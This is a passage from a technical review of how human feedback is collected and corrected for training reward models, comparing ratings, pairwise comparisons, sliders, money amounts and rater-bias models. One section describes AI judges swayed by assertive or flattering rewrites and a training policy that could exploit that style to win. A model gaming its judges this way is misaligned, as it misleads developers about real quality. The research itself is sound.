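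Kreutzer and colleagues attribute the advantage of ratings to their greater reliability once standardised, but their own results give reason to doubt this. Keeping only the most consistent raters made the ratings much more reliable, yet the translation score stayed at 28.1. With simulated feedback that contained no human noise, the scores were nearly the same, at 28.2 for ratings and 27.8 for comparisons. Ratings may have carried more information than comparisons, which matters with so little data. Even this is uncertain, because the simulation deliberately gave the better translation at most a 73% chance of winning a comparison. The experiment also predates modern language models, which need far less data to learn what a good translation looks like.

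*HelpSteer2-Preference* is the closest match to current practice. Wang and colleagues described it in 2024 as the first head-to-head test on adequately matched data. They trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on ratings and comparisons of the same responses and tested them on RewardBench.

| Training | Score |
|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, using only which response won | 91.5 |
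| Bradley-Terry with a margin for the grade | 91.5 |
| Bradley-Terry with the loss multiplied by the grade | 92.7 |
| Regression first, then the loss multiplied by the grade | 93.7 |
| The same, with extrapolated weights | 94.1 |

The best versions of the two approaches did about equally well, differing by 0.3 points, which is less than the standard error of roughly half a point. The plain Bradley-Terry model, which most developers use, scored 1.5 points below the regression model. It did worse mainly on safety and on hard chat questions, where the choice is often between a good answer and a great one, but did better on mathematics and code. Wang and colleagues conclude that the format matters less than whether the training uses all the information in the judgments.

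Combining ratings and comparisons worked best, which suggests that each contains information the other lacks. The last gain, from 93.7 to 94.1, came from moving the network's weights further in the direction that the second stage of training had moved them. Wang and colleagues chose the distance after trying more than 20 values, so some of that gain may be luck.

However, the annotators rated both responses before comparing them, so the two kinds of judgment were not independent. Someone who has just entered a 4 and a 3 is unlikely to prefer the 3. The difference in helpfulness ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with the graded preference, a much closer match than Bansal and colleagues found when they collected ratings and comparisons separately. We therefore can't infer from the near-equal scores how well comparisons would work if nobody had given ratings first. The comparisons may have been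 better because giving five ratings per response required careful reading, or worse because annotators wanted to be consistent.

### Can comparisons separate responses with equal ratings?

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, when two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators showed a consistent preference for one of them in 45.5% of cases. This seems to support comparisons strongly, and Wang and colleagues see it as evidence that comparisons detect finer differences than a five-point scale.

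The figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because guessing could also produce "consistent" preferences. Three to five people judged each pair, and the form did not allow ties, so people with no real preference still had to choose one response as at least "slightly better". If they each chose a "slightly better" response at random, three people would all agree 25% of the time. When four or five people judged a pair, Wang and colleagues kept only the three most similar judgments. Those three would all agree 62.5% of the time with four people and always with five.

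The reward models provide better evidence. Adding the comparisons raised the regression model's score from 93.0 to 93.7, and Wang and colleagues got poor results in early attempts to train Bradley-Terry models on comparisons derived from ratings. The comparisons seem to contain information that the ratings lack, but we can't tell from the 45.5% how much of it concerns tied pairs.

The same selection raises the agreement figures because it removes disagreement. Annotators' graded preferences initially agreed only moderately, at 0.49 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.88 after Wang and colleagues kept the three closest judgments for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs with the widest remaining disagreements and excluded pairs that averaged to zero.

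### Graded comparisons bunch in the middle too

When annotators grade how much better one response is, they are using a scale again, and some of the bunching returns. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, the grades ran from −3 to 3, with no zero option. After averaging and rounding, 22% of pairs were still at zero and another 33% were at "slightly better", so more than half the data was at or next to the centre.

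Annotators could not enter a zero, so every zero came from averaging. If two people find A slightly better and one finds B slightly better, the average of 1, 1 and −1 is 0.33, which rounds to zero. If 60% of people slightly prefer A and the rest slightly prefer B, three annotators will split in 72% of cases, and the pair will then disappear from the training data even though most people prefer A. Recording the votes as two to one would preserve the split.

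When many grades are "slightly better", as when many ratings are 3, we can't tell from the grades alone whether annotators were cautious or the responses were nearly equal. Caution does less harm in comparisons than in ratings, because "slightly better" still records which response the annotator preferred. It matters mainly when the loss uses the grade. If annotators then grade cautiously on technical topics, those pairs will count once when they should count two or three times, and the reward model will learn less from them.

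Giving less weight to slight preferences is reasonable if they are less dependable, and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* offers some evidence that they are. In this 2026 test of chatbots that remember their users, ten people judged the same pairs of responses again three days later, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response in 34 of 46 cases (74%) when they had first called it much better, and in 17 of 29 (59%) when they had called it slightly better. These samples are too small to be sure the difference is real, and some of the changes were probably to "about the same", which the form allowed, rather than to the other response.

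### Are AI judges better at comparing?

AI judges often match people more closely when they compare outputs than when they score them. In *TrustRoboReward* (2026), which tests reward models for robots, the best model's judgments correlated with human preferences at 0.55 when it compared and 0.42 when it scored. Every other model tested also did better with comparisons. Scores are also not very stable. Girrbach and colleagues found that at least one in five of a judge's repeated ratings differed from its most common rating for the same response.

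But AI judges still produce ties in pairwise comparisons. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), four judges compared passages that might answer a search query. The researchers swapped the order of each pair and recorded a tie if the verdict changed, which happened in about 24% to 45% of cases. The judges failed to distinguish even the best passages from unacceptable ones nearly a third of the time. A person would seldom find such a pair difficult, so the ties don't occur only because the passages are close in quality.

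Comparisons can also contradict one another, which scores can't do. In *TrustJudge*, Wang and colleagues found contradictions in about 15% of small groups of responses with a 70-billion-parameter Llama judge. Some were cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Most involved ties, as when A ties with B and B with C, but A beats C. This second pattern can be reasonable, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. The rate fell to about 4% when they added the judge's probabilities from both presentation orders and chose the most likely verdict, or used a similar tie-breaking method. A Bradley-Terry reward model also smooths out such contradictions, because it has to give each response a single number.

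*Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that rates like these exaggerate the problem, because judges contradict themselves mostly on close pairs, which often matter least for recovering the overall ranking. This is a good defence of comparisons for ranking ten chatbots, but it is less convincing for training a strong policy, whose responses to a prompt may all be close in quality.

The most serious evidence against comparisons concerns style. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) took pairs of chatbot answers, found which one an AI judge preferred, and had another model rewrite the losing answer to be more assertive, wordier or more flattering without changing its facts. Averaged over four open judges, the rewritten answer overtook the other in about 35% of cases when the judge compared the two directly, but in only 9% when it scored each answer from 1 to 7.

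A low rate of changed verdicts doesn't always mean that a judge is good, since one that gave every response a 7 would never change its verdict. In another test, Tripathi and colleagues gave the judges pairs of responses that followed all the instructions equally well, but one response in each pair had a distracting style. The scores tied for 85% to 93% of pairs, while the comparisons tied for only 2% to 7%. The ties were correct, because the judges were asked to assess only whether the responses followed the instructions. Bunched scores can therefore keep a reward model from learning irrelevant differences, though they can also hide relevant ones.

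Tripathi and colleagues tested whether the scores were merely insensitive to faults by pairing a correct response with one that broke one, two or three of its formatting instructions. When the style was unchanged, both comparisons and scores usually identified the correct response, so the scores did reflect real faults. When the faulty response was rewritten to sound more assertive, accuracy fell sharply for comparisons, especially if the response broke only one or two instructions, but barely changed for scores. However, a broken formatting rule is easy to spot, and scores might do worse if the fault were a subtle error in reasoning. The largest judges had 70 and 72 billion parameters and are well behind those available in late 2026, which may be less easily swayed by style.

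Tripathi and colleagues also showed how a model could exploit the weakness by making the answers of the three lowest-ranked models on a leaderboard more assertive without improving their content. The models climbed sharply when ranked by comparisons, but the ranking changed much less when it was based on scores. A policy in training has far more opportunities to find such a style than someone rewriting answers by hand. A developer who switches an AI judge from scores to comparisons to avoid ties should check whether the policy's answers are becoming more accurate or only more confident.

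## Do sliders, money amounts or mixed formats avoid the problem?

A pairwise comparison removes the rating scale but doesn't record how much better the winner is. Other formats are meant to keep that information without limiting raters to five categories. The simplest is a slider. The rater places a marker on a line between two labelled ends, and software records its position, usually as a number up to 100. Two responses that would both get a 4 on a five-point scale might get 72 and 79 on a slider, so exact ties become rare. But cautious raters can still stay near the middle, and a superb response can't be rated above the maximum.

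Psychologists call this kind of line a visual analogue scale. In the questionnaire studies by Simms and colleagues and by Preston and Colman, answers on very fine scales were no more precise or stable than answers on scales with six to nine categories. But participants didn't have to distinguish between two similar items, which is where a finer scale should help most.

### Where people put the marker

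Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, collected 68,371 slider ratings of chatbot responses from 1,500 people. Participants wrote their own prompts, read responses from up to four language models, and placed each response on a line from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded each position as a score from 1 to 100 but hid the number so that people would not anchor on particular figures. Kirk and colleagues chose a slider partly because researchers can convert ratings into rankings, but not the reverse.

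The scores spiked at 1, 50 and 100. The distribution was otherwise smooth, so people did not favor round numbers as some AI judges do, possibly because they couldn't see any numbers. The spike at 50 came from people who left the slider where it started. A 50 can therefore mean that the response was middling, that the rater couldn't tell, or that the rater didn't answer. A form that shows no marker until the rater clicks would at least keep unanswered questions from being recorded as 50.

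People used more or less of the slider depending on what they were rating. For the opening prompt, when the responses came from different models, most people used a wide range centred near the middle. Later in the conversation, both responses came from the model they had liked best, and their scores were higher and fell in a narrow band. Some of this narrowing is justified, because the later responses were better and more alike. But the same problem arises in reinforcement learning, where the policy writes all the responses to a prompt. Raters then use only a small part of the slider, so much of its extra resolution goes unused.

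### What machine translation uses sliders for

Researchers in machine translation have tried most of these formats. In the 1990s, evaluators scored translations from 1 to 5. WMT, an annual competition between translation systems, used the same scale in its first human evaluation, but *What's the Difference Between Professional Human and Machine Translation?* (2020) notes that people struggled to distinguish categories such as "most meaning" and "much meaning". WMT then switched to ranking. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) reports that people agreed more with one another, and with their own earlier judgments, when they ranked translations.

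Ranking had drawbacks too. Licht, Gao and colleagues (2022) point out in *Consistent Human Evaluation of Machine Translation across Language Pairs* that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems. A ranking also doesn't show how far apart two systems are. WMT therefore adopted direct assessment, in which an evaluator sees one translation at a time and scores it from 0 to 100 with a slider.

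The slider is only part of the method. The organisers of the 2019 competition also removed poor-quality ratings, standardised each annotator's scores and averaged the results, according to *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). Where they had enough annotators, they collected about 1,500 to 2,500 ratings per system. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) reports that they published both raw and standardised scores in 2020.

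With that many ratings, a noisy format can still compare systems well. If individual scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, the average of 2,000 independent scores has a standard error of 0.6. A reward model can pool what it learns from similar responses, but it has to tell individual responses apart, and each may have only one rating. The success of direct assessment is therefore weak evidence that sliders would give better reward data.

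Licht and colleagues found more agreement with their own scale than with direct assessment (an average of 0.55 versus 0.43, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their version of direct assessment used five categories, so the result isn't evidence against sliders. Their own scale had only four categories in that experiment, but these described precisely how much of the meaning a translation had to preserve. Clearer definitions may have helped more than extra categories would have.

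### When is a gap on a slider real?

A slider almost always records some difference between two responses, even if the rater sees none. Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026) measured this in *Same Words, Different Judgments*. They took 100 prompts from PRISM, each with two responses, and had 94 people either read the responses or hear them in a computer voice. Each person rated 20 pairs on a slider with hidden numbers, and also said which response they preferred or that the two tied.

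| | Readers | Listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Median gap on the slider when the rater named a winner | 34 | 20 |
| Average gap when the rater called a tie | 3.3 | 3.9 |
| Reliability of one person's rating | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Reliability of an average of about nine ratings | 0.74 | 0.81 |

If a developer converted every gap in scores into a comparison, many of these ties would become wins for whichever response happened to score a few points higher. Raters also scored the second response in a pair higher than the first, so some of those wins would depend on presentation order. Treating gaps below a cut-off as ties would help, but the right cut-off depends on the task. With a cut-off of 25 points, most of the winners that readers named would remain winners, while at least half of those that listeners named would become ties.

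Low reliability is a bigger problem. Only about a quarter of the variation in readers' scores came from differences between responses. The rest came from differences between people and from noise, which a slider also records. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability requires three or four raters per response.

Cutting a 100-point line into five equal categories would add a rounding error with a standard deviation of about 6 points. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that slider ratings still varied by about 22 points after they accounted for the rater, the AI model and the topic. Some of that variation reflects real differences between conversations, but rounding would increase it only to about 23 points. Rounding would lose more information for raters who use a small part of the line.

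*PRISM-X* also compares slider ratings with rankings by the same people. Kirk and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back to talk to four AI models. After each set of conversations, participants ranked the models and then rated them on sliders. The model they rated highest was the one they had just ranked first in 68.8% of cases, compared with the 25% expected by chance. Slider ratings therefore do not always preserve a person's ranking.

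On the sliders, people rated a model tuned to their own preferences slightly higher (by 1.46 points) than one trained on everyone's, while the two models' shares of first places did not differ significantly. But first places leave out most of each ranking, and when Kirk and colleagues used the full rankings, the evidence for a difference was only slightly weaker than with the sliders (p = 0.075 instead of 0.031).

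Slider ratings also depended on how the other models performed. Each time another model failed to answer the opening prompt because of a technical error, people rated the working models 1.69 points higher, which is more than the difference between the two best models.

### What comparisons can't show about whole models

Training can improve a model's responses to some prompts while making others worse. In *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) followed 100 test pairs through one training run and found that the average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs had a higher loss than at the start. A developer who can't improve everything has to decide which improvements matter most. Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm can always make this decision correctly from comparisons alone.

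The proof needs only two models that differ on two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the correct dose of a medicine and model 2 gives a dangerous one, but model 2 writes a slightly better birthday message. A developer of a health app would want model 1, and a developer of a greeting-card app might want model 2. They agree on which response to each prompt is better, so their comparison data would be identical. An algorithm given only those comparisons has to choose the same model for both developers, which is the wrong model for one of them. More comparisons would not help, because the developers would agree on those too.

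Bradley-Terry reward models estimate how much better one response is than another from how consistently people choose it. Whitfill and Slocum object that people would nearly always prefer a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and safe medical advice to dangerous advice. The two improvements would get similar differences in reward, although the second matters far more. Most datasets also contain only one comparison of each pair, which isn't enough to measure how consistently people choose one response.

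The proof doesn't establish how often this problem leads to a bad choice in practice. Developers can also use their own judgment, instead of the raters', to give some prompts more weight, but they can't get those weights from the comparisons.

Ratings contain some of the missing information, but a short scale limits how much. On a five-point scale, the largest gap between two scores is four times the smallest. In Whitfill and Slocum's illustration, correcting a medical error is worth 100 and a stylistic improvement is worth 0.2, a ratio of 500 to 1 that even a rater with no central tendency couldn't express with scores from 1 to 5.

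### How much would you pay for the better answer?

Whitfill and Slocum's alternative is to ask for an amount of money. The labeller chooses the better response and states the most they would pay to get it instead of the other one. The reward model then learns to make the difference between the two rewards match this amount, *w*:

loss = (*r*_better − *r*_worse − *w*)²

Money amounts aren't limited to a few categories, and $5 is five times as much as $1, which isn't true of ratings of 5 and 1. Whitfill and Slocum prove that using these amounts finds the best model if there are accurate amounts for every prompt and response, and if an extra dollar is always worth the same to the person.

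Five labellers made over 25,000 judgments of responses from existing chatbot datasets. In one example, a labeller valued a full answer about data structures 6.34 higher than a response that contained only an error code. In another, a labeller valued a more formal explanation of "nuclear family" only 0.13 higher than a chatty one. The labellers reported informally that each judgment took 6% to 10% longer than a plain comparison.

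However, the labellers never actually paid the amounts they gave. Whitfill and Slocum cite research showing that hypothetical and real offers are usually not very different, but people have little experience of buying a better answer to a stranger's question. Labellers also sometimes gave values relative to a reference improvement worth 1, instead of amounts of money. The training data has only one labeller per pair, and on a small separate set the labellers agreed about 67% of the time. They earned bonuses for agreement, which gave them a reason to avoid extreme figures if the bonus depended on the amounts as well as the choices.

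People also differ widely in the amounts they name. In *PRISM-X*, participants bid between $0 and $10 for a weekly subscription to each model. They were told that a successful bidder would pay the cost price instead of their own bid, so they had no reason to understate what a subscription was worth to them. They learned only afterwards that no subscriptions were available. The average bid was $2.96, and 18.2% of bids were $0, so answers in this format also clustered at one end of the range.

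After adjusting for model, topic and technical errors, Kirk and colleagues found that differences between people accounted for 62% of the remaining variation in bids and 23% in slider ratings. A raw bid therefore depends more on who gives it than a slider rating does. Some of the differences in bids may come from misunderstanding, since people who correctly answered questions about what a successful bidder pays tended to bid less. Still, a person's highest bid and highest slider rating went to the same model in 72.3% of cases.

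Whitfill and Slocum ask labellers how much money the difference between two responses is worth, which removes the effect of a person's general willingness to spend. Some labellers may still habitually name larger or smaller amounts than others, so they divide each labeller's amounts by that person's standard deviation. This brings back the problem with the wide-range rater, who may really see larger differences in quality that the division would hide.

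### Does training on amounts give a better model?

Whitfill and Slocum tested the data with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The policy's probabilities imply a reward for each response. They trained one model with ordinary DPO and another with a version that fits the money amounts, then measured how well each model's implied rewards predicted amounts in new data. The squared error was 55.92% lower for the model trained on amounts.

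This is less impressive than it sounds, because only one of the models had learned to predict amounts. Suppose the predictions and the true amounts both average zero, have a standard deviation of 1 and have a correlation of 0.3. The average squared error is then 1.4. Multiplying every prediction by 0.3 lowers it to 0.91, a reduction of 35%, though it adds no information. If the predictions had started with a standard deviation of 2, shrinking them to the same values would have reduced the error by 76%. Training on amounts teaches a model to shrink uncertain predictions, and training on winners does not. A fairer test would compare how strongly each model's rewards correlate with the amounts.

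Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the Bradley-Terry model must be wrong because the amounts don't follow the bell-like distribution they say it implies. But the model describes how often people choose each response in a given pair, not how differences in quality vary from one pair to another.

The best evidence for amounts comes from a simpler experiment that follows the logic of the proof. Labellers compared the responses of two models that differed on only three prompts, gave amounts, and then said which model they preferred overall. DPO identified the preferred model in 83.3% of 401 cases, and the version that used amounts did so in 90.3%. The two methods differed in 48 cases, and the one using amounts was right in 44 of them. The labellers may have tried to make their overall choices consistent with the amounts they had given, but the result suggests that amounts help with trade-offs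 between prompts.

Evidence from full training is much weaker. The table shows results for a seven-billion-parameter model trained on the real data. The first four rows show how often each version's implied rewards were higher for the better response in new pairs; random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Trained on comparisons | Trained on amounts |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
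| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

Training on amounts seems to have made the model respond more to substance and less to style, as Whitfill and Slocum intended. But both versions scored close to chance overall, and the results changed a lot with *β*, the strength of the penalty. With a weaker penalty, the version trained on amounts scored 65.0% on all pairs and the other scored 50.0%. With a stronger penalty, both scored 34.0%, well below chance. The method needs a larger test before a developer could rely on it.

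In another experiment, a reward model both supplied the labels and judged the results. The version trained on exact reward differences achieved an average reward 50% higher than DPO's. This shows the improvement that amounts could bring if people gave them without error.

### Picking the best and the worst

Best-worst scaling doesn't ask raters for numbers. A rater reads a small set of items, usually four, and picks the best and the worst. With four items, these two choices settle the order of five of the six possible pairs. If A is best and D is worst, only the order of B and C remains unknown. An item's score is usually the share of its sets in which raters picked it as best, minus the share in which they picked it as worst.

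Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, used both formats to measure how positive or negative words and phrases were. Best-worst scaling gave more reliable results for the same total number of judgments. But reading four chatbot answers could take several minutes, much longer than the moment it takes to read words and phrases.

If a prompt has one set of four responses and one rater, the scores are 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the middle two still tie. More raters or overlapping sets can break the tie. Like other comparisons, the format also can't show whether all four responses are excellent or all are poor.

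### Ratings first, then comparisons

Developers don't have to choose a single format. The best reward model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* learned from both ratings and comparisons. Fageot, Grossglauser and colleagues (2026), in *The Benefits of Diversity*, offer a more systematic way to combine them, called SCoRa. It treats a rating as a comparison between the response and an imaginary one of neutral quality. If the rating is just a thumbs up or a thumbs down, the formula has the same form as the Bradley-Terry one:

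P(thumbs up for A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_0))

Here *r*_0 is the neutral level, which the model learns from the data along with the rewards. Ratings and comparisons then provide evidence about the same rewards. SCoRa also has versions for longer and continuous scales, and for comparisons that record the size of the difference.

The formula shows why ratings are least useful for the best responses. In the table, the neutral level is 0 and A is always better than B by 1.

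| Rewards of A and B | A gets a thumbs up | B gets a thumbs up | A beats B in a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 73% | 50% | 73% |
| 4 and 3 | 98% | 95% | 73% |

When both responses are far above the neutral level, nearly everyone approves of both, but a direct comparison still distinguishes them as well as it would closer to neutral. Cheap ratings can therefore identify the good responses, and more expensive comparisons can rank them.

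Fageot and colleagues simulated ratings alone, comparisons alone and an even mix of the two with 100 items. When they chose items and pairs at random and assumed that a rating and a comparison take equal effort, all three worked about equally well, with comparisons alone slightly ahead.

A mix of ratings and comparisons did better under different assumptions: each comparison used three or eight times as much of the budget as a rating, a few items were far better than the rest, and errors about the best items counted most. The simulated raters gave all their ratings first, then mostly compared pairs with high estimated scores. In the most favourable case, the correlation with the true scores, weighted towards the best items, rose from about 0.6 with either format alone to over 0.9 with a mix. The exact split hardly mattered as long as each format got at least a tenth of the budget.

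These assumptions suit reward modelling fairly well, since training depends most on the order of the best responses, but the budgets don't suit it. In the most favourable case, the whole budget would have bought 1,000 ratings per item, and the gains were smaller with less money. The simulated ratings also share one neutral level, whereas a strict rater's neutral level is higher than a lenient rater's. A developer with many raters would have to estimate a separate level for each. SCoRa also wouldn't correct a rater who undervalues every proof they can't follow.

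Developers can easily copy this order of work even without the model. Comparing every pair among eight responses takes 28 judgments. Rating all eight and then comparing each pair among the top three takes 11 judgments. An excellent response with a cautious rating may never reach the comparisons, so a developer should also compare some responses chosen at random.

AI ratings could help decide how many human raters each pair of responses needs. Broukhim and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the same responses as their human raters. Where its ratings of two responses were furthest apart, one person rated the same response higher as the whole panel did for 76% to 78% of prompts, compared with 49% to 52% where its ratings were closest. They suggest using two human raters when the AI's ratings are far apart and three when they aren't. This assumes that the AI is right when its ratings differ widely. If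 it is wrong in those cases about some kind of response, such as one with an assertive style, the affected pairs would get fewer human checks.

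## How can clustered ratings be detected and corrected?

A developer often inherits ratings that nobody can collect again, because the annotators have left or the money has run out. If the dataset contains individual ratings with rater IDs, and several people rated some of the same responses, the developer can compare the raters and correct some of the differences between them. With only average scores, the developer cannot tell which raters were cautious.

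The simplest check is to compare the standard deviation of each rater's scores with that of other people's scores for the same responses. If it is 0.6 for one rater and 1.0 for colleagues who scored the same 50 responses, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But a wide spread doesn't prove that a rater is careful, because random scores are widely spread too. A second check is to plot each rater's scores against the average of everyone else's and fit a line. The line is too flat for both a cautious rater and a random one, but only the cautious rater's scores also have a narrow spread. Neither check can reveal a habit that all the raters share, so the developer needs reference scores from outside the pool to detect one.

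### Slopes and errors at each score

Suppose experts have agreed on reference scores for 100 responses, with 20 at each point of a five-point scale, and one rater has scored them all.

| Reference score | Scores from this rater | Average score | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | twenty 2s | 2.0 | +1.0 |
| 2 | ten 2s, ten 3s | 2.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | twenty 3s | 3.0 | 0 |
| 4 | ten 3s, ten 4s | 3.5 | −0.5 |
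| 5 | twenty 4s | 4.0 | −1.0 |

Every score is within one point of the reference, the average error is zero and the correlation is 0.91. A developer who looked only at those figures would think this was an excellent rater. The problem appears in a regression of the ratings on the reference scores:

slope = covariance of ratings and reference scores / variance of reference scores

Here the average rating rises by only half a point for each point of reference score, so the slope is 0.5. AI judges can show the same pattern, as GPT-5 did with the clock drawings.

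The average error at each reference score shows where on the scale the compression happens, which the slope doesn't. A rater who moves every score a fifth of the way to the middle has a slope of 0.8. So does a rater who gives 4s to responses worth a 5 and scores everything else correctly. The second rater does more damage, because responses worth a 4 and responses worth a 5 get the same score.

Random errors in the reference scores also flatten the slope. If only two thirds of their variance reflects real quality, even a perfect rater would have a slope of about 0.67. In Lyu and Thompson's comparison of AI judges with workers, the judges' average scores covered a much narrower range as the workers' ratings rose from 1 to 9. Central tendency would produce this pattern, but noise in the workers' ratings would have a similar effect. Averaging several experts' scores makes a better reference.

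### Separating quality from severity and caution

In most datasets, each rater has scored a different set of responses, so a low average could come from a harsh rater or a weak batch. Examination boards use many-facet Rasch models to separate the two. These are relatives of the threshold model, and they describe the odds that a rater gives one score instead of the score just below it. The model builds up the odds in four steps:

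1. Better responses have higher odds of the higher score.
2. A severe rater lowers those odds for every response they rate.
3. If raters score several aspects, such as coherence and correctness, the odds are lower for an aspect on which high scores are rare.
4. Each step up the scale has its own threshold, because a 5 may be much harder to earn than a 4.

In symbols, with *t*_k as the threshold between scores *k* − 1 and *k*,

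ln(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − *t*_k

Software can estimate all of these quantities together only if shared responses link the raters, directly or through other raters. These links can be sparse. *Detecting Rater Centrality Effects in Performance Assessments* (Jin and Eckes, 2022) cites a simulation that identified most of the severe and cautious raters even when only 5% of the candidates had scores from two people.

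This basic version can't represent central tendency, because it gives every rater the same thresholds. One remedy is to estimate separate thresholds for each rater. Another, which Jin and Wang proposed in 2018, is to multiply the shared thresholds by a single number for each rater, *ω*:

ln(P(*k*) / P(*k* − 1)) = quality − severity − difficulty − *ω* × *t*_k

When *ω* is above 1, the thresholds move apart, so the middle scores cover a wider range of quality. The table shows the scores a rater of average severity would give an excellent response (quality 3) if the thresholds are −3, −1, 1 and 3.

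| *ω* | Chance of a 3 | Chance of a 4 | Chance of a 5 | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 18% | 81% | 4.8 |
| 1 | 6% | 47% | 47% | 4.4 |
| 1.5 | 15% | 69% | 15% | 4.0 |

As with the wide-range rater, the data determine only the product of *ω* and the thresholds, so researchers have to fix the scale. In *Measuring Rater Centrality Effects in Writing Assessment*, Eckes and Jin (2021) set the average *ω* to 1 because they had no expert rater to serve as a standard. If all their raters were equally cautious, each would get an *ω* of 1 and appear normal.

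Researchers have begun to use these models on data about AI, mostly to study severity. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) adjusts the human ratings in OpenAI's summarisation dataset for differences in severity. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits one model to people who rated summaries and another to AI judges, and *Rating the Raters* (2026) takes a similar approach to hate speech labels. Both use the same thresholds for all raters, so their estimates of quality don't correct for cautious raters who avoid the ends of the scale. As *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) points out, most of these models also assume that a rater's severity doesn't depend on the order in which they see the responses. That assumption fails if raters' scores are pulled towards those they gave recent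 items.

### Which index finds the cautious raters?

Because estimating *ω* takes some statistical expertise, many researchers fit the basic model and then calculate an index of central tendency for each rater. Jin and Eckes compared four such indices.

The most common index is infit, an average of the squared differences between a rater's scores and the model's expected scores, adjusted for how much each score should vary. Its expected value is 1. A cautious rater's scores are supposed to be too predictable, so a common rule treats an infit below about 0.75 as a sign of central tendency. The second index is the correlation between a rater's errors and the expected scores, which should be negative for a cautious rater, who marks good work too low and poor work too high. The third is the standard deviation of the rater's own thresholds, which should be large, and the fourth is the standard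 deviation of the raw scores, which should be small.

Jin and Eckes tested the indices on simulated exams with 25 raters, each with a known *ω*. Two raters scored each of 1,000 candidates on four criteria. The table shows how strongly each index correlated with *ω* as the criteria became more unequal in difficulty.

| Index | Difficulty from −0.75 to 0.75 | −1 to 1 | −1.5 to 1.5 | −2 to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
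| Infit | −0.89 | −0.71 | −0.04 | 0.60 |
| Correlation of errors with expected scores | −0.95 | −0.98 | −0.98 | −0.98 |
| Spread of the rater's thresholds | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Spread of raw scores | −0.90 | −0.93 | −0.95 | −0.96 |

Low infit can reveal central tendency when the criteria are about equally difficult, but when they are very unequal, central tendency raises infit instead. Suppose a response's expected scores on four aspects are 2, 2, 4 and 4, and a cautious rater gives it four 3s. Every score is a point off, so infit is high, which normally suggests an erratic rater. If the expected scores had all been 3, the same ratings would have matched them perfectly and infit would have been low. Aspects could easily be this unequal in a reward dataset that scores both coherence, which most modern responses have, and complexity, which many lack.

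The other three indices did well, but the simulation favored them because it generated scores from a model that includes *ω* and gave every rater a comparable group of candidates. Jin and Eckes warn that the spread of raw scores is reliable only if each rater has a representative sample.

They also analysed a real German speaking exam in which 31 raters used both a four-point and a three-point scale. A rater's infit on one scale was almost unrelated to their infit on the other (a correlation of 0.09), while the spread of their raw scores was fairly consistent (0.76). Some of that consistency could come from the candidates, since a rater with a varied group would have a wide spread on both scales.

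Fixed cut-offs are less trustworthy than the rankings, so it is safer to look at the raters with the most unusual values. One rule treats it as a sign of central tendency when the correlation between a rater's errors and expected scores is below −0.30. In Eckes and Jin's two studies of writing exams, the lowest correlation was −0.18, so that rule would have flagged none of the 30 raters, even though their estimates of *ω* ranged from 0.69 to 1.44. The lowest infit in the first study, 0.75, belonged to a rater whose *ω* was 1.03, or almost exactly average.

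### Does the correction change which response wins?

In the first writing study, 18 raters scored 307 essays, and in the second, 12 raters scored 206. Eckes and Jin estimated the quality of each essay with and without *ω*. The two sets of estimates correlated above 0.99, but essays moved in the ranking by an average of 4.0 places in the first study and 3.6 in the second, and by as many as 24. If a course had admitted the writers of the best 20 essays out of 307, three of the 20 writers would have been different.

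Eckes and Jin rightly regard such shifts as serious for the candidates. For a reward model, an average shift of about 1% of the ranking is small, but the estimates differed more for the worst essays and for the very best, where order matters most in training. The shifts don't prove that the corrected order was better, because nobody knew the essays' true quality. However, the model with *ω* fit the ratings somewhat better, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

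Jin and Eckes cite a 2018 study by Wind and colleagues, who found that an automatic essay scorer reproduced the central tendency in its training ratings. Jin and Eckes suggest removing raters who show this tendency from such data. This makes sense for a regression reward model if plenty of other ratings remain. If the developer converts ratings into pairs, removing these raters could discard good data, since they may still put responses in the right order.

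### Standardising each rater's scores

Per-rater standardisation is the easiest correction. The developer subtracts a rater's mean from each of their ratings and divides the result by that rater's standard deviation. This increased agreement between the students' ratings in Kreutzer and colleagues' translation study. In this example, the first two raters scored the same four responses, and the third scored four different ones.

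| Rater | Ratings | Mean | Standard deviation | Standardised ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 2, 3, 3, 4 | 3 | 0.71 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Wide range | 1, 3, 3, 5 | 3 | 1.41 | −1.41, 0, 0, 1.41 |
| Accurate, with a strong batch | 4, 4, 5, 5 | 4.5 | 0.50 | −1, −1, 1, 1 |

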